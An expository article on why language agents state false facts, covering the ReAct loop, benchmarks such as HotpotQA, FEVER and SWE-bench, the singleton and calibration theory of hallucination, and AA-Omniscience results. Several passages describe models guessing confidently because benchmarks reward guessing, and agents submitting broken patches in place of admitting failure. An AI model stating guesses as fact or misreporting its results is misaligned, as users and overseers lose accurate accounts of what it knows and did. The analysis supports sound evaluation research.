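# Language agents and the factual errors they inherit from their base models

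## Language agents, their tasks and what counts as a factual error

A language agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats this until it has answered a question or completed a task. WebGPT, a 2021 system that browsed the web to answer questions, was an early example. Many current agents write and repair software. The model inside an agent is called its base model. Base models sometimes produce false statements in fluent prose, and an agent can act on a false statement as easily as on a true one. For example, it may search for a court case or try to install a software package that doesn't exist.

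An agent may inherit such errors from its base model, but they can also come from tools that return bad results or software that drops or garbles text. A wrong final answer looks much the same whatever the source.

### From predicting text to choosing actions

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$. To produce text, software starts from a given text, called the prompt, draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. A question in the prompt makes an answer a likely continuation, and a few worked examples placed before the question influence the continuation further. Training on very large amounts of text stores a lot of information in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's parametric knowledge is the information it can output from its weights alone,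 and a closed-book test measures this by withholding search and other tools.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models are stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next. Anything that should influence the next step has to be in the context, which is all the text the model sees at that moment, including its own earlier output. A program can turn an unchanged model into an agent by maintaining this context across many calls. The program sends the context to the model, extracts an action from the reply, executes it, appends the result to the context as text, and calls the model again.

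Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, give the setting a compact notation. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. Its context is

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and its policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ is the probability of each action given that context. In a language agent the base model does most of the work of the policy, since $a_t$ is text that the model generated after $c_t$. The full record of one attempt is a trajectory. An observation usually shows only part of the environment (one web page, one room), so something has to fill in the rest, and often that is parametric knowledge. And $a_t$ becomes part of $c_{t+1}$ whether or not it was a sensible thing to do.

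Real agents add parts to this skeleton, and the framework of Sumers and colleagues, CoALA for short, is a handy map of them. Working memory holds what the current step needs. Long-term memory holds past experience (episodic), facts (semantic) and skills (procedural), with the model's weights counted as skills alongside the agent's code. External actions affect a website, a robot or a conversation. Internal actions retrieve from long-term memory, write to it, or reason over what is in working memory. A decision cycle proposes candidate actions, sometimes evaluates several, then executes one. The map gives a first idea of where a false statement could lodge. One agent in the survey stores notes after failed attempts, such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", and a false note of that sort would reach every later attempt that uses it. (CoALA uses "grounding" for external actions. In the literature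 on factual errors the word has a different meaning: support for a claim in a source or observation that the agent actually has.)

### Questions and tasks as sequences of decisions

The notation covers tasks as different as answering a question and tidying a kitchen. Four test sets used in the ReAct experiments illustrate this.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions designed to require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For one question, the system must name the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. The article on Mother Love Bone gives his name, Andrew Wood, and an article on another album, *Return to Olympus*, links Wood to the answer, Malfunkshun. Other questions require a comparison, such as between the number of NBA teams that Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant played for. In the easier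 of two official settings, the system receives ten paragraphs, two of which contain the needed facts. In the harder one, it must find those facts in the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The usual score is exact match with the reference answer, and a more lenient score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words.

An agent gets only the question, which serves as $o_1$. Its first action might be `search[Mother Love Bone]`, and $o_2$ is then the opening of that article. The agent searches once or perhaps twice more and ends with `finish[Malfunkshun]`.

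The items in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) are claims rather than questions. Annotators wrote all 185,445 of them by extracting and altering statements from Wikipedia. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. The correct label is "supported", and verifying it takes two articles, one for the riots' location in Los Angeles County and one for the county's population rank. The other labels are "refuted" and "not enough info". Under the strict score, a verdict of supported or refuted counts only if the system also returns the right evidence sentences. The original baseline system reached 50.91% accuracy on labels alone and 31.87% with evidence required, so more than a third of its correct labels came without the right evidence. An agent that ends with `finish[REFUTES]` returns only a label, so it can be scored only on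 label accuracy.

FEVER labels are also based on the evidence in Wikipedia's text rather than on whether a claim is true in the world. The guidelines advised annotators to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info" even when they had a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships. A model answering from parametric knowledge might well choose "refuted", which would be marked wrong even though the model had said nothing false.

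The remaining two test sets replace the encyclopedia with an environment that the agent can act on. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) simulates a household that an agent explores through text. It has six types of task, and a typical instruction is to put a hot potato on the countertop. The opening observation lists the furniture and appliances but not what is inside them, so the agent has to search. A successful action returns a confirmation, while a failed one returns "Nothing happens" without giving a reason. The main score is the share of tasks completed. A secondary score gives partial credit, so an agent that puts a cold potato on the countertop is credited with meeting one of three conditions. Parametric knowledge is useful here mostly for guessing where things are, and a wrong guess may add only a few steps.

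WebShop is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, give the example of a shopper who wants black-and-blue sneakers with puffy soles, good in rain, for under 90 dollars. The agent searches, clicks on products and options, and eventually clicks "Buy", at which point it receives the reward

$$r = k \cdot \frac{n_1 + n_2 + p}{N_1 + N_2 + 1}.$$

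Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of attributes (waterproof, soft sole) and options (colour) the shopper requests, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are how many of each the chosen product has. The term $p$ is 1 if the price is within the shopper's limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $k$ lowers the reward if the product is the wrong type. A waterproof black-and-blue sneaker at 80 dollars with a hard sole earns 3/4. The task score is 100 times the average reward. The success rate counts only purchases with $r = 1$, and human experts achieved 59.6%.

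None of these scores counts false statements. An agent can reach the answer "Malfunkshun" through an invented fact, and it can fail a kitchen task without saying anything untrue because it ran out of steps. To find factual errors, a person or another model has to decide what to look for and then read the trajectories.

### Four failures that look alike

In the Malfunkshun question, if the agent opens no article and states that Wood came from Soundgarden, it makes a false statement about the world. If it opens only the Mother Love Bone article and reports that, according to the article, Wood's former band was Malfunkshun, the answer is true, but the claim has no grounding in the source it cites because the paragraph in the dataset never mentions Malfunkshun.

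An agent can make a reasoning error even when it has all the facts it needs. For example, Malfunkshun's only album came out after Wood's death, so a careless reader could wrongly conclude that Malfunkshun was the later of his two bands. Finally, a search for "Apple" might return an article about the fruit. The agent then lacks useful information but has not yet said anything wrong. Whether it searches again, admits that it has no answer, or guesses is a separate matter.

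People use the word "hallucination" for most of these errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) it means a plausible falsehood. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factuality. It defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, so a model that repeats a mistake from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes in-parameter hallucination, where the model's stored information does not support the output, from in-context hallucination, where the documents it was given do not. The Soundgarden answer may be an in-parameter hallucination, while attributing to the Mother Love Bone article something it never mentions is an in-context one.

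The in-parameter/in-context distinction is useful for agents because search changes the context but not the weights. The exclusion of learned falsehoods is harder to accept here. If a model learns a popular myth in training and an agent built on that model repeats it, that is about the clearest case of an inherited error, yet the definition in *HalluLens* would exclude it. The definition is also hard to apply. *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs* (Weng, 2024) notes that searching an entire training corpus for every generated sentence is impractical, so researchers usually treat the corpus as a proxy for world knowledge and check the output against the world. Studies of in-parameter hallucination therefore tend to measure factual error, however they define hallucination.

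In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to settle the matter by requiring every evaluation to specify what counts as true, which part of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Output is a hallucination if it implies a claim that is false on those terms. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but agrees with the real world, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on which of the two the evaluator specified as authoritative.

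The same definition extends to actions. An agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons has hallucinated a button. An agent that reads the page correctly but clicks the wrong button has made a planning error, and one that ignores the goal has failed to follow instructions. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) likewise treats agent hallucinations as actions unfaithful to what the agent has been given or has observed. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) use a much broader definition that includes erroneous operations in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication, even doing sub-tasks in the wrong order. Under that definition, nearly any mistake by an agent counts as a hallucination, so the term is little help in finding where a false fact came from.

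An intermediate definition works better for that purpose. Under it, a hallucination is a plausible statement or action that neither the facts nor the available evidence supports, whether or not the falsehood was in the training data. Reasoning errors and searches that return nothing are separate categories.

### The inheritance claim and its rivals

Once the failures are separated, the claim that agents inherit errors can be tested. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as $H_h[M_m]$, a model $m$ inside a harness $h$. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software that assembles the context, executes actions, handles retries and controls when the agent stops. If an agent's factual errors come from the base model, they should persist when the tools or harness change and the model stays the same, and they should change when a different model is used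 with the same harness and tools. Testing this requires a crossed comparison, which varies one component at a time on matched tasks.

Comparing error rates is not enough, though. Two agents can each get 20% of questions wrong and have no mistakes in common. The sharper test is whether the same false statement turns up on the same item. It also helps to ask the base model for each fact closed-book first. Inheritance predicts

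$$P(\text{agent wrong} \mid \text{model wrong closed-book}) > P(\text{agent wrong} \mid \text{model right closed-book}).$$

Even this has a confound, because obscure facts are probably both harder to learn in training and harder to find by search. Running the same harness with a second model that has learned the obscure fact would help distinguish the two explanations. A good search tool can also correct an error in the answer without changing the model's weights, so the base model may still make many errors even if the agent makes few.

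An agent's factual errors can also come from its tools rather than its base model. An outdated article or a broken lookup should mislead different models in similar ways, and repairing the tool should remove the error. The agent loop is another possible source. The harness may cut off a relevant sentence, or a mistake from step 3 may stay in the context and distort step 12. Errors from the loop should become more common as trajectories lengthen, and should disappear when the same model gets the same evidence in a single clean call. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly advises ruling out the evaluator and the execution environment before blaming any of these sources. For example, one public run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, reported a success rate of 69.6% while its result file marked every task as unresolved.

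Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, excluded that run and one other from a statistical analysis of the SWE-bench leaderboard, which is among the larger attempts to separate the model's contribution to agents' performance from the harness's. The analysis measures task success, not false statements, so it bears only indirectly on the inheritance of errors. Across the remaining 166 runs, 53% of the variance in ability was associated with the model, 38% with the harness and 9% with the particular pairing. That split is hard to trust because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. Among the 35 runs where models and harnesses were crossed, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, though the interval for the model's share was wide, from 54% to 93%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) similarly found that, across its benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the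 gap between the best and worst harness.

Other comparisons had the opposite result. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, moving one model to a different harness raised its score by 11.0 points out of 100, while swapping the model inside a fixed harness changed the score by only 5.1 to 6.0 points.

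These results conflict less than they seem to. The share of variance attributed to models or harnesses depends on how much each varies in the sample, and Bulut's leaderboard covers submissions from October 2023 to September 2026, a period in which models improved enormously. The *DeltaScience* swaps involve only one model, a smaller version of it and one competitor. A fairer estimate requires running every model in every harness several times, the design *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out for medical tasks. Repeated runs make it possible to separate a real mismatch between a model and a harness from ordinary variation between runs. The same design would also work for counting false statements.

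## Why language models state false things

An agent can inherit false statements from its base model. A statistical theory explains why the base model would produce them even if every sentence it learned from were true. The theory first covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, and then the later training that turns the text predictor into an assistant.

### Facts that appear only once

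A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison before, because the answer follows from rules. Arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from text about other people. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a calibrated pretrained model states falsehoods of this arbitrary kind at a rate close to or above the share of arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

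A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if, whenever it states each of a group of claims with probability $z$, those claims have an average frequency of $z$ in real text. The definition applies to claims rather than words because people can word the same claim in many ways.

The proof relies on Alan Turing and I. J. Good's estimate of how much a sample has missed. Suppose a training text contains ten birthday statements. Five give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a person who appears nowhere else in the text. A statement picked at random from the ten has a 2 in 10 chance of giving a birthday that the other nine don't, because only two of the birthdays appear once. So another birthday statement drawn from the same source has a roughly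 20% chance of giving a birthday the text doesn't contain. With high probability, the error of this estimate for a sample of $n$ statements is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ (ignoring logarithmic factors), whatever the distribution of facts.

A model that only repeated sentences from its training text would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated. It would give the birthdays in that text a total probability of 100%, when they make up only about 80% of the text it is supposed to predict. A calibrated model has to put about 20% of its probability on birthdays that were not in its training text. It has no basis for choosing among 365 dates for a new person, and 364 of them are wrong, so its error rate is about $0.2 \times 364/365$, or 19.9%.

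The general bound holds with probability at least $1-\eta$:

$$g(H) \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3}{\eta}\cdot\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}.$$

Here $g(H)$ is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear once, divided by the number of training documents $n$. $\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$ measures how far the model $g$ is from being calibrated to the real distribution $p$. The next term is small if plausible falsehoods $H$ far outnumber true facts $F$, and the last is small if there is a lot of training text.

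The bound assumes idealised conditions. The world doesn't change, the documents are independent draws with at most one fact each, and none contains a falsehood. A "regularity" condition also requires every unseen claim to be equally likely to be true, given the training text. (Kalai and Vempala prove weaker versions of the bound that relax this condition.) But the bound applies to any learning algorithm, so it doesn't depend on how the model is built or on its generating one word at a time.

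This version works poorly for birthdays. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so at 99% certainty the third term is $300/364$, or 0.82, and a singleton rate of 20% gives no guarantee. This version works better for lunches, because there are far more false combinations of person, food, place and day than true ones.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors repair this with a theorem about questions. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a fixed set, and the training text may also contain "I don't know" as a response. With probability at least 99%,

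$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $s$ is the singleton rate among $N$ training examples, $\delta$ is a simpler measure of miscalibration, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). Take 100 million birthday examples, of which 20% are singletons, and a calibrated model ($\delta = 0$). The floor is $0.2 - 0.0055 - 0.0146$, or 18.0%. The same theorem guarantees that some calibrated model does no worse than about 20.1%, so the singleton rate nearly fixes the best result that calibration allows. With only a million examples the floor drops below 8%, because the guarantee is looser for small samples.

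The theory also identifies facts that pretraining gives models no statistical reason to get wrong. Einstein's birthday is one, and so are most citations, since even an obscure paper tends to appear on several web pages. Yet invented citations are among the best-known errors of language models. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, though much of that increase could be due to more lawyers using AI. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, because the weights that store article titles also have to store everything else. A June 2026 report by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, offers some support for this. Among models with downloadable weights, it found a strong relationship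 between size and the share of factual questions answered correctly.

### From judging statements to generating them

Singletons are one of several causes of error. The more general result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* connects generating text with the simpler task of deciding whether a statement is valid.

Half of the items in this task are valid statements drawn from the training distribution $p$. The other half are drawn evenly from the set $\mathcal{E}$ of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge: look up the probability $\hat{p}(x)$ that it gives to statement $x$, and label $x$ valid if that probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of items that this judge gets wrong (the subscript stands for "Is-It-Valid"), and let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements. Then the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

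$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Both ways the judge can fail lead to errors in generated text. If it accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If it rejects a true one, the model gives a low probability to something that appears in real text. A calibrated model must give its low-probability statements, taken together, the same probability they have in real text, and nearly all of those statements are false. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of failure concerns only half of the items.

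The birthday example illustrates the inequality. For a person absent from its training data, the model gives each date a probability of $1/365$. That is below the threshold of $1/364$, so the judge rejects every date for that person, including the right one. If such people account for 20% of the valid statements, the judge is wrong on 10% of all items, which is half the 20% error rate found above.

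The reduction is useful because statisticians have long studied why classifiers fail, and those reasons all apply to generated text. One reason is that a model is too limited for the task. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same phrase with "He", such a model has only the words "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time, averaged over the two prompts.

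A more recent example is counting letters. The language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spells the word out and gets the correct answer, 1. So the inequality covers at least some reasoning errors, although the singleton theorem does not.

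A model that always answers "I don't know" has an error rate of zero, because abstention counts as a valid response. This is consistent with the inequality, since such a model is badly calibrated and its $\delta$ is large. The inequality rules out a model that is both calibrated and free of errors on facts it had no way to learn.

Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. The usual training loss is the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over real text, which is low when the model gives real text a high probability. If the statements above the threshold get too little probability in total, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, and shrinking the rest to compensate, would reduce the loss. $\delta$ equals the size of the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so a model flexible enough to make the adjustment will have $\delta$ near zero once training has settled at a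 minimum.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Developers can still teach a finished model to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites studies in which a model's internal activations, and the consistency of its answers to related questions, help to predict whether an answer is right. Training can use these signals, and several established training methods reduce hallucination. But when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

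"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes false statements to developers optimising models for tests that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability $q$ of being right, guessing has an expected score of $q$, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and even a random guess at someone's birthday, right one time in 365, does slightly better on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

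One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests software repair, so the incentive to guess applies to agents too. An agent that reports that it couldn't find the bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken patch. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn points when a search finds no clear answer.

The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score of an answer is then

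$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q > t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) An answer held with 60% confidence has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so abstaining is better. At 80% confidence the expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, and the model should answer. Setting $t = 0$ brings back ordinary grading.

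Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind. Stating the threshold in each question is newer. Without a stated threshold, no single policy is best under every penalty, because a cautious model does better under some and a bold one under others. With a stated threshold, answering only when confidence exceeds it is always the best policy. Researchers can then check whether a model follows that policy by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

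The paper also recommends changing the main benchmarks instead of adding more specialised tests of hallucination, because developers compete on the main ones. Artificial Analysis has moved slightly in this direction with its Intelligence Index, a widely used composite score. According to Sebastian Raschka, 10% of the total in version 5.0 comes from accuracy on a factual test and 5% from not hallucinating on the same test. This gives models a modest incentive to abstain, though accuracy still carries twice the weight.

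This part of the theory is less well supported than the part about pretraining. The observation about expected scores is trivially true, and the review of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists. But how strongly models respond to it is an empirical question, because benchmarks influence training only indirectly, through what developers choose to reward, and developers could also reward abstention directly.

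### Objections and omissions

Both papers reject the claim, made by several writers, that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates, though few people would want to use it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites related proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover everything valid. This suggests that developers who want to prevent hallucination must decide how much they are willing to leave unanswered.

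A better objection is that calibration may be the wrong condition. Kalai and Vempala's argument requires the model's probabilities to match reality at many levels, for claims rather than words, and they concede that this may be intractable to measure. The later paper improves on this by requiring a match at only one threshold. The evidence that actual models meet the condition is still indirect. It is mainly an OpenAI plot showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards. The model only had to pick a letter to answer those questions.

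The plot also points to a limit that matters more for agents. An agent's base model has been through later training, and a theorem about calibrated models no longer applies to it. The singleton rate can explain why models tend to invent arbitrary facts, but it can't predict how often a particular product will do so today.

Both papers also assume that the training text is true. Real training text contains myths and mistakes, and models repeat them. The later paper discusses this under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" and predicts error rates above its lower bounds as a result, but it does not analyze the problem formally.

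Whether an error is a learned myth or a guess affects how to test whether it was inherited. A myth that is common in the training text should produce much the same false answer each time, while a guess about a singleton may change with every attempt, as the three answers about Kalai's birthday did. If researchers count an error as inherited only when the agent and base model make the same false statement, they will probably catch most of the myths but miss many of the guesses. Asking the base model the same question several times would help catch more of the guesses.

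Language models also get easy questions wrong. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how consistently a model answers such questions correctly. The best score was 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). Errors on easy questions are unlikely to occur because the facts are rare in the training text, so some other cause must account for most of the remaining 7.6%.

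### How often current models are wrong without tools

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) separately measures what a model can recall and what it does when it can't. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, ranging from law to software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty. Models work without tools or documents and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

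Another model then grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and $a$ abstentions, the main measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

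Accuracy is a share of all questions, while the hallucination rate is a share of only those the model did not get right. A combined score, originally called the Omniscience Index and now the net score, is $100(c-i)/(c+p+i+a)$. It deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of $t = 0.5$ in the scoring rule above.

In November 2025 the highest accuracy was 39%, and only three of 36 models had more correct answers than incorrect ones, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Accuracy has since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 67.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September. An October update removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new set than on the original. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on the updated set, with an accuracy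 of 79% and a net score of 67.

| Model | Question set | Correct (% of all) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong (% of all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | original | 39 | 81 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | original | 65.4 | 63.6 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67.2 | 72.6 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79 | about 57 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | at least 45 | 4.2 | at most 2.3 |

The last column follows from the other figures. For Fable 5.2, the gap between 79 and 67 means that about 12% of all answers were wrong. That is 12 of the 21 questions in every hundred that it did not get right, or about 57%. Rounding in the published figures means that the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. (For the Fable models, Anthropic's software passes some safety-flagged questions to other Claude models, so a few of the answers are not Fable's own.)

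A model can have the highest accuracy and still answer wrongly in most of the cases where it doesn't have the answer, partly because those cases are becoming fewer in newer models. GPT-5 was wrong on about half of all questions and Fable 5.2 on about an eighth, though the question sets were different. A user of the newer model would therefore see far fewer false answers, even though its hallucination rate still looks alarming.

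A high hallucination rate does not prove overconfidence either. Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and correctly estimates a 60% chance of being right on each of the other 40. If each wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer everything. It will get about 24 of the uncertain questions right and 16 wrong, for an accuracy of 84% and a net score of 68, compared with 60 if it had abstained on those 40. Yet its hallucination rate is 100%, because it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on every question it didn't get right. Readers can't tell from the published figures how many of Fable's wrong answers were reasonable guesses of this kind.

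A model can become more willing to guess without its index score changing. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, correct answers rose by 1.8 points and wrong ones by about the same amount, so the score stayed the same. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a more useful change in OpenAI's models. The hallucination rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. This is good evidence that developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable.

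Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is the most cautious of the strong models. Voss gives its hallucination rate as 4.2%, the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. The accuracy threshold is necessary because a model can easily reach a low rate by declining most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third on the full list with a rate of 8%.

Whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon is more reliable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each wrong answer loses one point, Fable is well ahead. If each loses nine points, the penalty for a 90% threshold, Fable would score $79 - 12 \times 9 = -29$ per hundred questions. A model with only 45% accuracy and Gemini's hallucination rate would score about $45 - 2.3 \times 9 = 24$. Neither model answered under that rule, and Fable might abstain more often if the instructions stated the penalty.

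Memorisation of the published questions is unlikely to be the main reason models do well on the test. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

A model that recalls little but abstains readily can be a sensible choice for an agent. Jackson and colleagues give the example of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. They suggest that such models may suit work with tools, since admitting ignorance can trigger a search. Recall is still useful with tools, because a model that doesn't recognise an acronym in the question may search for the wrong thing.

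## The loop of reasoning, acting and observing

Search helps an agent only if the agent looks for the right information and uses what it finds. Before 2022, researchers mostly studied reasoning and searching separately. Chain-of-thought prompting got models to write out intermediate steps before answering, but gave them no access to sources. WebGPT searched and read web pages but did not write out its reasoning. ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting") puts reasoning and searching in one stream of text. Yao and colleagues used the same loop to answer questions and to make decisions in household tasks and online shopping.

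### Thoughts as actions

An agent chooses from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions that its environment accepts, such as `go to fridge 1`. ReAct enlarges that set to

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible texts. Yao and colleagues call an action from $\mathcal{L}$ a thought. The context then grows in one of two ways:

$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (c_t, \hat{a}_t) & \text{if } \hat{a}_t \text{ is a thought,} \\ (c_t, \hat{a}_t, o_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

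A thought changes what the model reads at the next step but not the environment, so it brings back no new information. In the ALFWorld household, the reply to every thought is "OK." False beliefs can therefore easily enter the agent's context through thoughts. If an agent tries to take a knife from an empty drawer, the reply "Nothing happens" at least hints at the error, but if it writes that the knife is in the drawer, the reply is "OK." and the false sentence stays in its context.

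*Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes a sleep-coaching agent whose actions also include recording beliefs about the user and talking to the user. Recording a belief produces no observation, but talking does, because the user can reply that the agent has got something wrong.

For HotpotQA and FEVER, the environment is a small interface to Wikipedia with three actions. `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the article with that title or, if there is none, a list of similar titles. `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the find command in a browser. `finish[answer]` ends the attempt. The loop is short:

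```
context = worked examples + question
repeat up to 7 times:                  # 5 times for FEVER
    thought, action = model(context)
    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    observation = run(action)          # search[...] or lookup[...]
    context = context + thought + action + observation
return no answer
```

The harness has to stop the model as soon as it has written an action. Otherwise the model would write a plausible observation of its own.

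The base model was PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and its weights stayed fixed. It learned the format from handwritten worked examples, six for HotpotQA and three for FEVER. In one example, the question is whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. The annotator searches for Milhouse, notes in a thought that the paragraph doesn't explain the name, and runs `lookup[named after]`, which returns a sentence about Richard Nixon. For questions like this, the model writes a thought at nearly every step. Household tasks can take more than 50 actions, so there the model decides when to write one.

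### One question under four prompts

The paper's main example is a HotpotQA question about what device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program Apple originally designed the remote for. The program is Front Row, a media player for Mac computers, and the expected answer is the keyboard's function keys. Yao and colleagues ran the question with the full ReAct prompt and with three reduced versions that left out the thoughts, the actions and observations, or both.

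| Prompt | Statement | Where it came from | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | An iPod can control the program | Memory | No |
| Reasoning only | Apple designed the remote for Apple TV | Memory | No |
| Reasoning only | The iPhone, iPad and iPod Touch can control Apple TV | Memory | Yes |
| Acting only | Apple designed the remote for Front Row | Observation | Yes |
| Acting only | "Yes" (the final answer) | Neither | Not an answer |
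| ReAct | Apple designed the remote for Front Row | Observation | Yes |
| ReAct | The function keys can also control Front Row | Observation | Yes |

With reasoning only, the model's second statement is true and its conclusion follows from the two statements, but the answer is wrong because the first statement is false. This is a small case of error propagation, in which a later step goes wrong because it relies on an earlier false statement. Writing out the steps makes the mistake easy for a reader to find, but nothing in the context could have corrected it.

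The acting-only agent has the opposite problem. It searches for the remote, then for Front Row, and finds the right article. It has all the evidence it needs, but it ends with `finish[yes]`. The error does not come from a false fact in memory, and a better search tool would not have prevented it.

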